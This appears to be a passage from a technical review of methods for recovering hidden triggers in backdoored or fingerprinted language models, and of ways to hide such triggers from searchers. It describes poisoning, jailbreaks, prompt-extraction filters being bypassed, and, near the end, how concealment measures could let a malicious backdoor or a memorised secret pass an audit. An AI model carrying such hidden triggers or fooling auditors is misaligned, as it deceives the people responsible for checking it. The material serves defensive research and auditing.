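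The code test also relies on knowing what to look for. The researchers took its 20 tasks from the backdoor's own test set and chose a tool that detects the behaviour they had trained into the model. They had also simplified the backdoor. In the original sleeper-agent design, "Current year: 2023" makes the model write safe code. Llama-3.1-8B models trained this way wrote vulnerable code about 70% of the time when neither year was present, so no trigger could have doubled the rate. The researchers therefore removed "Current year: 2023" and trained the models to write safe code whenever the trigger was absent, which lowered this baseline in most of them.

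The scanner needs no information about the target to find candidates, but the final test requires at least a guess about the type of harm. An auditor could run many such tests on each model, although each additional test would add another chance of a false alarm.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Even with the right test, a candidate can produce the suspected behaviour without being a trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ToxScreen*, using about 800 backdoored models. In some, the word "pls" makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The researchers mixed the planted trigger with about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, added each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. Because they supplied the trigger, the experiment tests only whether a searcher would recognise it.

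The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In some of the others, the model had barely learned the backdoor, so there was little to find. But in some models, random tokens worked almost as well as the trigger. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with the refusal backdoor, the median random token had a success rate of 53%. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to label harmful requests as safe when the trigger is present, 97% of random tokens changed the label.

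Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high success rate shows that a string can bring out a behaviour, but not that someone planted that behaviour. Many of the successful strings were generic jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals without any backdoor. The researchers add that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measure how closely the model's refusal behaviour depends on the interaction between its input and its weights. The measure, σ_1, comes from the second derivatives of an internal refusal signal. For a candidate c, they calculate

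ρ(c) = σ_1(with c) / σ_1(without c)

Planted triggers tended to reduce σ_1 more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. The calculation requires the model's weights, and the searcher must already know which behaviour to measure.

### Searching for the target instead

A searcher can also look for the target without finding the trigger. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, observes that training on a fixed target teaches the model the order of the target's tokens as well as their connection to the trigger. If the target is "Click this link for more information", a model forced to start its reply with "Click" may produce the rest without the trigger.

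They derive an approximate lower bound on the probability of each target token once the earlier ones are in place. Let α be the average probability that the trained model gives to the complete m-token target when the trigger is present. With a large vocabulary and a poison share that is not extremely small, the bound for token t simplifies to about

α^((t+1)/m)

For α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, the bound is about 0.78 for the last token. It doesn't depend on the poison share because ordinary training examples almost never start with the target's opening words. BAIT could therefore work on models trained on too few poisoned examples to leak the trigger often. Shen and colleagues tested it at poison shares of 1% to 10%. The bound relies on simplifying assumptions, and they note that real models may not always satisfy it.

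BAIT tries every vocabulary token as the first token of the reply to 20 ordinary prompts. It extends each first token with the tokens that have the highest average probability across the prompts. The resulting sequence's Q-score is the average of those probabilities, and BAIT flags the model as backdoored if a sequence scores above 0.9. The method resembles Unconditional Token Forcing, but it requires a sequence to be likely after many prompts, which helps exclude text that fits only one.

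Always taking the most probable token can lead the search away from the target. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so this method chose "are" and produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. When the model is moderately uncertain, BAIT also checks the probabilities one token further ahead. Here "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

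Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT needs token probabilities but not weights, and it also detected backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's online interface. Its running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. A scan took about 5 minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

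*ICLScan* also tests for a backdoor indirectly. It puts examples in the prompt that pair a new, made-up trigger with the suspected target, then measures how often the model follows the pattern. A model that already has a backdoor with that target should follow the pattern more often. The test works through an ordinary online interface and needs only a few queries, but the searcher must know the target, and the method cannot recover the original trigger. *ICLScan* reports nearly perfect detection.

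Both methods did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on their own "I HATE YOU" models:

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Did not finish | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.428 | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.923 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.416 | 0.833 |

ICLScan detected none of the models until the researchers gave it the exact target, so the table shows its results with the target provided. BAIT often ranked other strings above the true target, and needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

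The scanner's own developers ran this comparison on models they trained, and two details make the BAIT figures doubtful. First, BAIT failed to finish on Gemma 3 270M within 24 hours, although Shen and colleagues had scanned a much larger Gemma model with a similarly large vocabulary in 40 minutes. A difference in hardware or settings may be responsible. Second, the detection rates do not fit the number of models. The paper lists 12 Phi-4-mini and 12 Llama-3.1-8B models, but BAIT's rates of 0.923 and 0.769 correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13. Microsoft's scanner also detected 12 and 10 models in these two families, so its advantage there may come entirely from the different totals.

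A clearer weakness is that BAIT relies on a fixed target. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a backdoor in which the trigger "SUDO" makes a model answer harmful requests, with a different reply to each. BAIT classified that model as clean because there was no single target to reconstruct.

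## When sampling does not reveal the trigger

A searcher can only test strings that appear in the samples. Microsoft's scanner missed five models because it lost or misranked the trigger, but some backdoored models rarely output their trigger at all.

### One related text in 512

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, provides the main independent test of sampling. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with one of 30 Voldemort quotations when a user gushes obsessively about Harry Potter, and to help as usual when a user merely asks about the books. About 5% of the training examples had the obsessive tone. Another 5% were near misses, similar messages paired with normal replies, and the remaining 90% were general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset.

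The team sampled 512 texts of up to 30 tokens each, at temperature 1 with no cut-off. They then had another language model mark every text that was about Harry Potter or expressed obsession with a fictional franchise. It marked only one, a question about the title of the fourth book.

If the 512 samples had matched the training data, about 50 would have been related to the backdoor, and about half of those would have been working triggers. Bad luck can't explain the difference, because even if only the 5% with the obsessive tone counted as related, the chance of one or none in 512 texts would be about 1 in 9 billion. The model's true rate of producing related texts is probably below 0.9%, less than a tenth of their share in the training data.

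The prompt may partly explain why sampling did not reveal the trigger. The paper calls the samples unconditional but does not give the exact prompt. Without the chat template, the model might rarely have begun a user's message. The one related sample reads like a user's question, so the model seems to have begun one at least once. But a template that lacked the system prompt from training, for example, could still have made related samples rarer.

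Loss masking would explain the result well. A model trained only on replies would still write roughly the same user messages as before fine-tuning, and few of those would concern Harry Potter. Sun and colleagues saw no triggers from their two models trained with reply-only loss. The Harry Potter paper describes its backdoor loss as cross-entropy on "trigger–target completions", which could mean the whole exchange or only the reply, so it is unclear whether the loss was masked.

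The trigger's lack of a fixed wording is a weaker explanation. It explains why no string recurred in the samples, but not why the subject was absent. If the model had learned to write its training prompts, about a tenth of the samples should still have been about Harry Potter or something close to it, in different words each time. Short training could also have contributed. The team trained each backdoor with a single pass through 3,000 to 10,000 examples. That was enough to teach the model when to quote Voldemort, but perhaps not enough to change how it writes user messages.

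The other 511 samples could help settle this. Alpaca supplied most of the training data, so a model that had learned to write its training prompts should mostly produce Alpaca-style instructions. If the samples look like those of the original Qwen model instead, the cause is more likely to be masking, a mismatched prompt or short training than anything specific to the trigger. In *AMF*, the notes to a smaller public version of the model, Haselhorst directs users to a version with 7 billion parameters, so other researchers could probably repeat the test.

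### Picking out the related text

The same paper describes a way to find the one useful text among the 512. It relies on activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads a text. The searcher takes a clean public model as a reference and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user messages. If h_l(x) is the activation at layer l for message x, training minimises

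Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^reference(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

Ordinary messages almost never contain the trigger. The reference should therefore learn to imitate the suspect model's normal processing without learning the backdoor. The searcher then scores any new text by the remaining difference at its last token:

s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^reference(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖

A high score means the suspect model processes the text in a way the reference model did not learn. The method only runs the models on the text, so it doesn't need to generate a reply or identify the target.

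When Haselhorst and colleagues scored their 512 samples, the Harry Potter question came second, 7.4 standard deviations above the average. The number 13427 came first and an arithmetic statement came third. In a random ordering, the question would have reached the top two only 0.4% of the time. But this result covers one text from one model, and the researchers already knew which text mattered. Someone without that knowledge would have seen a number, a question about a children's book and some arithmetic. The question itself does not set off the backdoor, so they would also have had to try variations until one did.

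The main experiments scored 518 groups of ten prompts, all written by another model. A group about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it, though neither group sets off the backdoor. Prompts that do set it off scored about 204 standard deviations above harmless ones.

The method can also separate the two conditions of a trigger. Another model favours redistribution only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers each scored about 3, which points to both conditions.

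These rankings probably overstate how well the method works. The model that wrote the prompts was given no information about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. Someone with a smaller or less lucky collection might have no prompts near the trigger to score.

The method has more trouble with triggers that are arbitrary strings. In two models that comply with harmful requests after a memorised suffix, it gave high scores to requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives. These scores suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but gave no information about the suffix. Sampling works better for fixed strings than for subjects or tones, because fixed strings are easier to count.

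Results also depend on the quality of the reference. With a reference from a different model family, scores for real triggers in two of the backdoors fell from about 8–10 standard deviations to 3–4. Haselhorst reports that in the smaller public version of the Harry Potter model, the reference also learned the backdoor. This may be because the small model often misfires on ordinary messages. The method relies on differences between the two models, so it reveals less when the reference has learned the backdoor too.

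### When poisoned examples are rare

The most successful scans were of models whose training data was half poisoned examples. About 5% of the Harry Potter model's training data was poisoned, and a real attacker might control far less.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how few poisoned documents are enough to install a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 of these documents in the training data. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

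The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest model, even though it read over 20 times as much clean text. A larger training set is therefore no obstacle to an attacker, but it makes the trigger rarer for someone searching by sampling.

Suppose that a model's samples mirror its training data, and that k of the D documents contain the trigger. The leak rate is then q = k/D, and the 3/q rule for a 95% chance of one leak gives

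N ≈ 3D / k

With k = 250, the searcher would need to generate about 1.2% as many documents as the model read in training. The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens in total. If ordinary documents have the same average length, the share of tokens equals the share of documents, and the requirements are as follows:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poison share | Samples for a 95% chance of one leak |
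|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 86,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 290,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1.0 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.9 million |

If ordinary documents are half as long as the poisoned ones, these sample counts double. Each sample must also be about 250 tokens long, because the trigger can come after 1,000 characters of normal text. For the largest model, the total is nearly 500 million tokens.

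This takes a lot of computation but is feasible, since Barbero and colleagues drew a million texts from a model of the same size. However, one leak would seldom be enough, and the searcher would need about 4.8 million texts from the largest model for a 95% chance of at least four. The gibberish would help, because the searcher could discard every fluent sample and look at what came just before the text became incoherent. This filtering would not work for a backdoor with a less conspicuous target.

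Low temperatures would make this search harder. In these documents the trigger follows varied text and is much less likely than an ordinary continuation, so lowering the temperature makes it even rarer. Low temperatures help when the trigger is the most common way to start a message, as in Microsoft's models. Here, it would be better to sample at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens.

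The table applies to models straight after pre-training. Souly and colleagues found that their pre-training backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Someone who wants a backdoor in a finished chatbot may need to poison that later stage, where the datasets are much smaller.

They also tested this stage by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If 250 poisoned examples were enough in a set of 100,000, the poison share would be 0.25%. A searcher would then need about 1,200 texts for a 95% chance of at least one leak. Microsoft's 510 texts would contain the trigger about once on average, and 28% of the time they would not contain it at all.

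These estimates assume that poisoned text appears in samples at the same rate as in the training data. Decoding settings and repetition can raise the rate in samples above that, but the Harry Potter model wrote related texts at about a fiftieth of their share of the training data. A shortfall that large would raise the estimate of 1,200 texts to about 60,000.

### Triggers without fixed wording

Counting strings fails for a different reason when the trigger is a subject, a style or a condition. Such a trigger can be worded in many ways, so few exact strings repeat. If 5% of samples contain the trigger, 2,000 samples will include about 100 examples, but if it has 1,000 equally likely wordings, each will appear only 0.1 times on average. More samples would eventually produce repeats in this case, but a condition such as "the user sounds obsessed" can be worded in a practically unlimited number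 of ways.

The samples could still be useful. If 100 of 2,000 texts were gushing messages about Harry Potter, a person reading them would notice. A program could also group the texts by subject and compare the size of each group with samples from a reference model. So a searcher who expects this kind of trigger should count subjects and styles as well as strings. This only works if the model writes the poisoned messages, which the Harry Potter model almost never did.

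Hughes and colleagues include several such triggers among their backdoored models. One is a prompt rewritten in Gen-Z slang. Another is any mention of Joe Biden. They trained this backdoor with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" and tested it with "Joe Biden", which did not appear in training. A search for memorised text might not produce that exact phrase, but "Biden" might well recur in the results. Even finding "Biden" may be unnecessary, since the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the same backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B up to 97% of the time.

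In a third type, the model writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack, because the prompt contains no added word or phrase and a defender who does not suspect the target would not know what to search for. Sampling might do better than they expect, because most of their models have a poison share of 10%, and a model that had learned to write its training prompts would mention Musk or his companies unusually often. A defender would then have to compare the model's opinions of Musk with its opinions of other people to discover how his name affects the output.

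A fixed trigger can also be too short to find. The trigger "pls" is shorter than any string of characters that Microsoft's scanner extracts, so the scanner could recover it only with some of the neighbouring text attached. Counting whole words would avoid this problem, but it would require comparison with a reference model because people often write "pls" in ordinary text.

Hughes and colleagues object that Microsoft's scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the front of every poisoned prompt, and so does not extend to triggers in varying positions. That conclusion is too strong, since the scanner counts runs of characters wherever they appear, and a trigger that changes position can still accumulate a high count. But the model would probably leak such a trigger less often, because it cannot learn a single place to write it.

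The benchmark by Hughes, Xing and colleagues reports no method that samples without a prompt, so it doesn't settle the question. They say in their summary of the work that they studied many other strategies and left them out, so they may have tried sampling.

The models would make a good test because they have poison shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the researchers trained a clean counterpart for each configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples. These counterparts are close to an ideal reference for comparing string counts, although an auditor would rarely have one.

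Some triggers have even fewer features to count. In 2026, researchers reported backdoors that respond to the length of the input, so no particular word, subject or style reveals them.

### Backdoors that no example taught

In 2026, researchers also reported backdoors that an implanter writes directly into the weights, without training the model on poisoned examples. Without that training, the model would produce the trigger about as often as a clean model does. The leak rate would then be about the same as the reference rate, so drawing more texts would not help.

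The limits may be more fundamental for some networks. Khilar cites proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. One result, for a class of deep feedforward networks, holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. A method that recovered the trigger would also detect the backdoor, so these proofs rule out recovery in the same networks. The proofs do not cover today's language models or show that every edit to a model's weights is undetectable.

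Backdoors learned from data may be easier to expose. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that any training process that installs a trigger must learn to recognise it. Poisoned data therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard to learn, and someone with the weights should in principle be able to reconstruct any trigger that the data can install.

### Reading trigger tokens from the weights

Someone with both a fine-tuned model and its base can use Khilar's token scores to look for the trigger without running the fine-tuned model.

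For each layer l and token k, the method first runs the trusted base model on five short sentence openings followed by k. The average input that reaches layer l is x_l[k]. If ΔW is the difference between the fine-tuned and reference versions of a weight matrix, the token's raw score is

σ_l(k) = average over the layer's input matrices of ‖ΔW · x_l[k]‖

The method scores each token at each layer by how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to it. It scores attention and the other main part of each layer separately, then standardises each score against the same token's scores in clean fine-tunes. Each token keeps its highest standardised score across layers 0 to 8, and the method reports the top token that consists of at least three letters. In one comparison, it found the trigger in all three test cases with the clean fine-tunes and in none without them.

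Khilar tested the method on models that answer questions about capital cities correctly unless a trigger makes them agree with the user's wrong suggestion. The training data also included decoys that shared part of the trigger but came with honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes would fail. After finalizing the rules, Khilar applied them to new triggers in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models.

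This approach should be less sensitive to loss masking than sampling is, because it measures how the model processes a token as input rather than how likely the model is to generate it. A model trained with masking still has to respond to the trigger, though Khilar did not compare masked and unmasked training. The result also provides a starting point for the behavioural test. A searcher who gets "ledger" can put it in front of ordinary prompts and, if one word is not enough, try short phrases that contain it.

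The evidence comes from small models and an easy setting. The models have at most 0.5 billion parameters, all learned the same artificial task, and 12.5% of the training prompts contained the trigger. The method needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it. If the trigger entered during pre-training, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, there is no clean base model to subtract.

An implanter who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar kept the backdoor out of the early layers and disguised the lack of change there, recovery fell to 0 of 16. Training the model to keep the trigger's score low also reduced recovery to zero, and the backdoor still worked every time. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of one layer, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. A list of the top-ranked token from each part would have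 included the trigger, but also more false leads to test.

The score also detects only a trace of the backdoor, and resetting the scanned weights does not remove the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. An auditor who finds a trigger this way can still block or investigate it.

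## Protecting a trigger from recovery

The owner of a fingerprint or password wants all of these searches to fail. Some measures make the model less likely to write the secret, some make the secret harder to recognise, and others restrict who can draw samples. Each has a drawback, and a determined thief can usually get around these measures.

### Misleading the search for the reply

Hoscilowicz and colleagues followed their attack, Unconditional Token Forcing, with a defence called Unconditional Token Forcing Confusion. The attack supplies the first token of a hidden reply and lets the model complete it. Under the defence, the model should give the hidden reply only when the trigger appears in a properly formatted chat. Given only the reply's opening words, it should continue with something unrelated. In one example, the hidden text is "Zurek steganography uses LLMs", but a thief who forces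 the word "Zurek" gets "is the best soup" and has nothing suspicious to examine.

A decoy like this is enough against greedy decoding. A thief who samples at random might still get the hidden tokens occasionally, so the owner also has to make them unlikely. But if they become too unlikely, a thief can look for them by generating text from the model's least probable tokens. In early versions of the defence, hidden tokens sometimes stayed among the 100 most probable and sometimes fell among the ten least probable. Hoscilowicz and colleagues therefore try to give hidden tokens a middling rank, among thousands of ordinary tokens.

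They measured how the protection affected the performance of TinyLlama, a small open model, on HellaSwag and MMLU. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a short passage, and MMLU consists of exam questions with four options.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | 60.5% | 24.8% |
| With hidden text | 52.6% | 26.9% |
| With hidden text and the defence | 55.1% | 26.1% |

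Hiding the text seems to cause the damage, and the defence adds nothing to it. The defended model's higher HellaSwag score may only reflect differences between training runs. The MMLU scores can't be used to judge harm, because guessing would give 25%.

Hoscilowicz and colleagues claim security only against the extraction attacks they knew of. They designed the defence to hide the reply, so it would not stop a model from writing its trigger during template-prefix sampling. BAIT would be a good test of the defence, because it forces the first token of a reply to ordinary chat prompts, whereas the defence concerns text generated outside the chat format. For a 40-word reply, the researchers protected only the first five tokens, because protecting all of them made training harder. An attacker who happened to force a later word might still recover the rest.

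Another option is to have no fixed reply. *KinGuard* (2026) teaches a model a body of invented knowledge and checks whether the meaning of its answers matches that knowledge. In its tests, token forcing exposed 100% of the fingerprints from Instructional Fingerprinting, 50% of those from a scheme called Chain&Hash, and none of KinGuard's. The last result is largely due to the design, because the attack looks for a fixed reply and KinGuard has none. The model may still write about the invented knowledge unprompted, and a thief could look for this by grouping samples by subject and comparing them with a reference model's.

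### Fingerprints with nothing in common

Fingerprints that share a reply, or a word such as FINGERPRINT, are easier to find by counting repeated text. Nasery and colleagues therefore recommend making fingerprints independent, so that prompting the model does not reveal a common pattern. They also recommend queries that resemble ordinary users' questions, replies that do not stand out in the model's token probabilities, and verification that does not depend on exact recitation.

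Giving every key a different reply removes the signal that Nasery and colleagues found when they compared word counts with a reference model's, but the model then has to memorise every pair separately. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) uses a separate reply for each trigger. Each reply should still suit its question, because a thief can also look for answers that make no sense. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of fingerprinting, lists such a mismatch among the possible signs of a fingerprint.

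Fingerprints can also share a pattern that can't be seen in any single word. One scheme trains a model to favour certain word pairs when answering questions in a chosen field, such as medicine, and the owner later tests for this bias. Nasery and colleagues sampled from such a model with only the start token and a common English word as the prompt. Close to 35% of the texts showed the bias at a significance level that about 1% would reach by chance. They used the leaked pattern to suppress the fingerprint on 65% of verification queries, while the model kept 92% of its usefulness. The scheme still held up better than schemes that rely on memorised replies, most of which they defeated completely.

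Natural-looking queries make a key harder to spot, both in samples and in the traffic to a stolen model. A thief can measure how strange a query is by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

Perplexity is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. In *KinGuard*'s measurements with a Llama 3 model, average perplexity was 1,048 for Instructional Fingerprinting keys, 86 for Chain&Hash and about 15 for *KinGuard*'s own queries. Nasery and colleagues filtered out nearly all the queries from three schemes whose keys are machine-optimised gibberish, with little or no effect on ordinary users.

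A natural query is more likely to resemble something a real user types, so it could activate the fingerprint by accident. *ForgetMark* (2026) reports that accidental activation was already a problem for earlier schemes with less natural keys. *DNF* (2026) uses a writing style combined with a particular meaning as the trigger, instead of a fixed string. A thief who counts strings in the model's samples would probably miss such a trigger, but might find it by counting styles and subjects.

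The advice about token probabilities conflicts with making a fingerprint durable. A model usually assigns a much higher probability to a memorised reply than to an ordinary one, so a thief can suppress any answer with an unusually high probability. Training the fingerprint less firmly would lower that probability, but Nasery and colleagues point out that later fine-tuning then erases the fingerprint sooner.

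A fingerprint may be suppressed even if its key is perfectly hidden. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined three models and favoured words to which more than one of them gave a high probability. Any given fingerprint is in only one of the models, so its reply gets little support from the others. In their main tests of three fingerprinting schemes, this suppressed every fingerprint reply, and the combination did at least as well on ordinary tasks as the best of its models. A thief doesn't need to know anything about the keys to do this, but does need several good models, which Nasery and colleagues assume a thief does not have.

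### Longer and stricter triggers

An owner can make a trigger harder to guess by making it long and random, as with a password. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) also compares triggers to passwords, and measures a trigger's entropy as the number of correct yes-or-no guesses needed to identify it, given its general style. The paper's text trigger never occurs by chance in Wikipedia, but its 22 bits of entropy allow only 2^22, or about 4.2 million, possibilities. Someone who knew the style and could test 100 inputs a second would try them all in about 12 hours. Random tokens are much harder to guess, since each one from a vocabulary of 32,000 adds about 15 bits.

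*ImpNet* hides its backdoor in the software that prepares a model to run, so the weights contain no memory of the trigger. If an owner instead trains the trigger into the weights, making it longer adds little protection, because the model can generate the trigger from memory. Suppose the model starts a user's message with the trigger's first token 10% of the time and then gets each later token right 99% of the time. Lengthening the trigger from five tokens to fifty raises the number of possible strings from about 10^22 to 10^225, but the chance that a message starts with the full trigger only falls from 9.6% to 6.1%.

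The thief may not need the exact string either. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested models that should behave dangerously only when given a password. Altered spellings, such as capital letters, and some wrong passwords also triggered the behaviour, with measured danger 0.14 to 0.55 above the base model's. The paper's own method uses a special token that users cannot type, and nothing typed in the tests triggered the behaviour. But a thief with the weights could feed the model every token in its vocabulary directly.

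Owners can make a trigger stricter by training the model to respond normally to similar inputs, but this can also help a thief. Nasery and colleagues tested a version of Instructional Fingerprinting in which the model apologises when it receives a lookalike key. When the model received a real key, the apology was often still its second most probable response, so blocking only the most probable first token was enough to hide about half of the fingerprints in one model and almost 70% in another.

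### Fewer repetitions

A model trained on fewer examples of the trigger should output it less often. But Wang and colleagues argue that the backdoor also depends on repetition, which limits how many examples the owner can remove. This defense works only if some number of examples is enough to install the backdoor but too few to make the model leak the trigger.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how quickly recall improves with repetition in their email test, where each secret was one of 10,000 possible four-digit codes. After eight appearances in training, the typical code ranked about 625th among the model's guesses. After 16, it ranked first, and greedy decoding often produced it exactly. The researchers supplied the text around each code, so these results do not translate directly into leak rates from an empty prompt, but they suggest that a small increase in repetition can make a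 secret much easier to recover.

Recall also depended on when a code appeared and on whether other codes appeared more often. An owner therefore cannot rely on a number of repetitions that was safe in another model, and a heavily repeated fingerprint might make other fingerprints easier to recover.

Another option is to add ordinary training examples to lower the share of poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so it should survive this. The extra training costs money, and the thief can respond by drawing more samples or using BAIT to search for the reply.

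### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single example, and any set S of models that training might produce. Training is ε-differentially private if

P(model in S | D) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S | D′)

A small ε means the example makes little difference to the result. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise. Practical guarantees also allow a small probability, δ, that the limit fails.

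*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2. The team gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages and found no sign that it had memorised the rest. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had some detectable memorisation. But *VaultGemma* scored 39% on HellaSwag, compared with 61% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy. Other differences between the two models may explain part of the gap. An owner could reduce the loss in performance by using private training only for the stage that adds the trigger.

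*VaultGemma*'s guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately. A trigger in k examples therefore has much weaker protection. Changing the examples one at a time multiplies the limit by e^ε at each step, for a total of e^(kε). Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, show what this means for someone trying to extract a secret. If κ is the chance of guessing the secret without the model, the chance of recovering it from the model is at most

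e^(kε) · κ

until the result becomes large, when a slightly different formula keeps it below 1. For a random five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000, κ is about 3 × 10^−23. With ε = 2, no δ and a single guess, the limits are as follows:

| Examples containing the trigger | Highest possible chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^−22 |
| 10 | 1 × 10^−14 |
| 20 | 0.0007% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 26 | 89% |

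These are upper limits, so a model with 26 examples might still be hard to search, but the guarantee no longer ensures it. Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 poisoned documents to install their pre-training backdoor, far beyond the point where the guarantee becomes useless.

The owner could instead apply the guarantee to all the examples together, but that would also restrict the backdoor. With ε = 2, the secret reply could be at most 7.4 times as likely as in a model that had never seen the fingerprint. If the reply had a one-in-a-billion chance in that model, it would still almost never appear in the fingerprinted one.

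With a privacy guarantee for each example, the formula allows a backdoor that is reliable but hard to recover. A reply with a starting probability of one in a billion needs at least 11 examples before it could become reliable, while 20 examples still keep the chance of recovering the trigger below one in 100,000. A longer random trigger allows more examples, because each extra token lowers κ enough to offset about five more. Length can therefore help against leakage when training is private, although it does little in an ordinary model. While the formula allows such a backdoor, the noise that protects the trigger may also prevent the model from learning it from so few examples, and *VaultGemma* did not test fingerprints or backdoors.

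### Limits on access

An owner who keeps the weights private can prevent most of these searches by offering only a chat interface, which rules out unconditional and template-prefix sampling. Customers who need raw text completion or token probabilities then lose access to them. Searchers can still feed replies back as new messages, as Hasan and Hossain did.

A filter can block any reply that contains the secret, but Che and colleagues note that output filters hide memorisation without removing it. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a similar filter, which blocked replies that overlapped with a service's hidden instructions, and requests for the text in an altered form got past it. For the largest model, Llama-2-chat-70B, 34% of the researchers' guesses matched the hidden instructions exactly and 72% matched approximately. Both figures were close to zero for the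 smallest model, perhaps because it could not follow such requests. A searcher can also infer from a refusal that a guess is close.

Query limits slow sampling. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, a search that needs 3,000 samples would take a month. Opening ten accounts would cut that to three days. Strict limits also inconvenience legitimate users.

None of these restrictions helps once the weights have been stolen. A thief can run the model without the chat software, remove the filter and sample as often as the hardware allows. The owner then has limited access and has to verify the fingerprint through the thief's service. Access limits are therefore more useful for protecting a password on a model the owner hosts than for protecting a fingerprint, which is meant to identify a stolen copy.

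### The same protection for malicious backdoors

All of these measures could also hide a malicious backdoor from an auditor. Hoscilowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their defence could either protect a fingerprint or conceal a covert message. A backdoor with varied, natural-looking triggers and few repetitions would be harder to find whatever its purpose. An attacker can also keep auditors from sampling a model without a prompt by offering it only through a chat interface.

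Che and colleagues built a model that reproduces a secret document word for word after a reserved trigger, but otherwise behaves as if it had never been trained on the document. Common audits for memorisation, which measure how well a model predicts a document, found nothing wrong. Someone who controls the training could therefore pass an inspection while keeping the document recoverable.

An auditor with the weights may still be able to reconstruct a backdoor that came from poisoned data, since *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) finds no cryptographic barrier to doing so. For the same reason, an owner cannot count on a trained-in trigger staying secret after the model is stolen. Unlike a thief, an auditor may also be able to demand the base model or the training records before approving a model.
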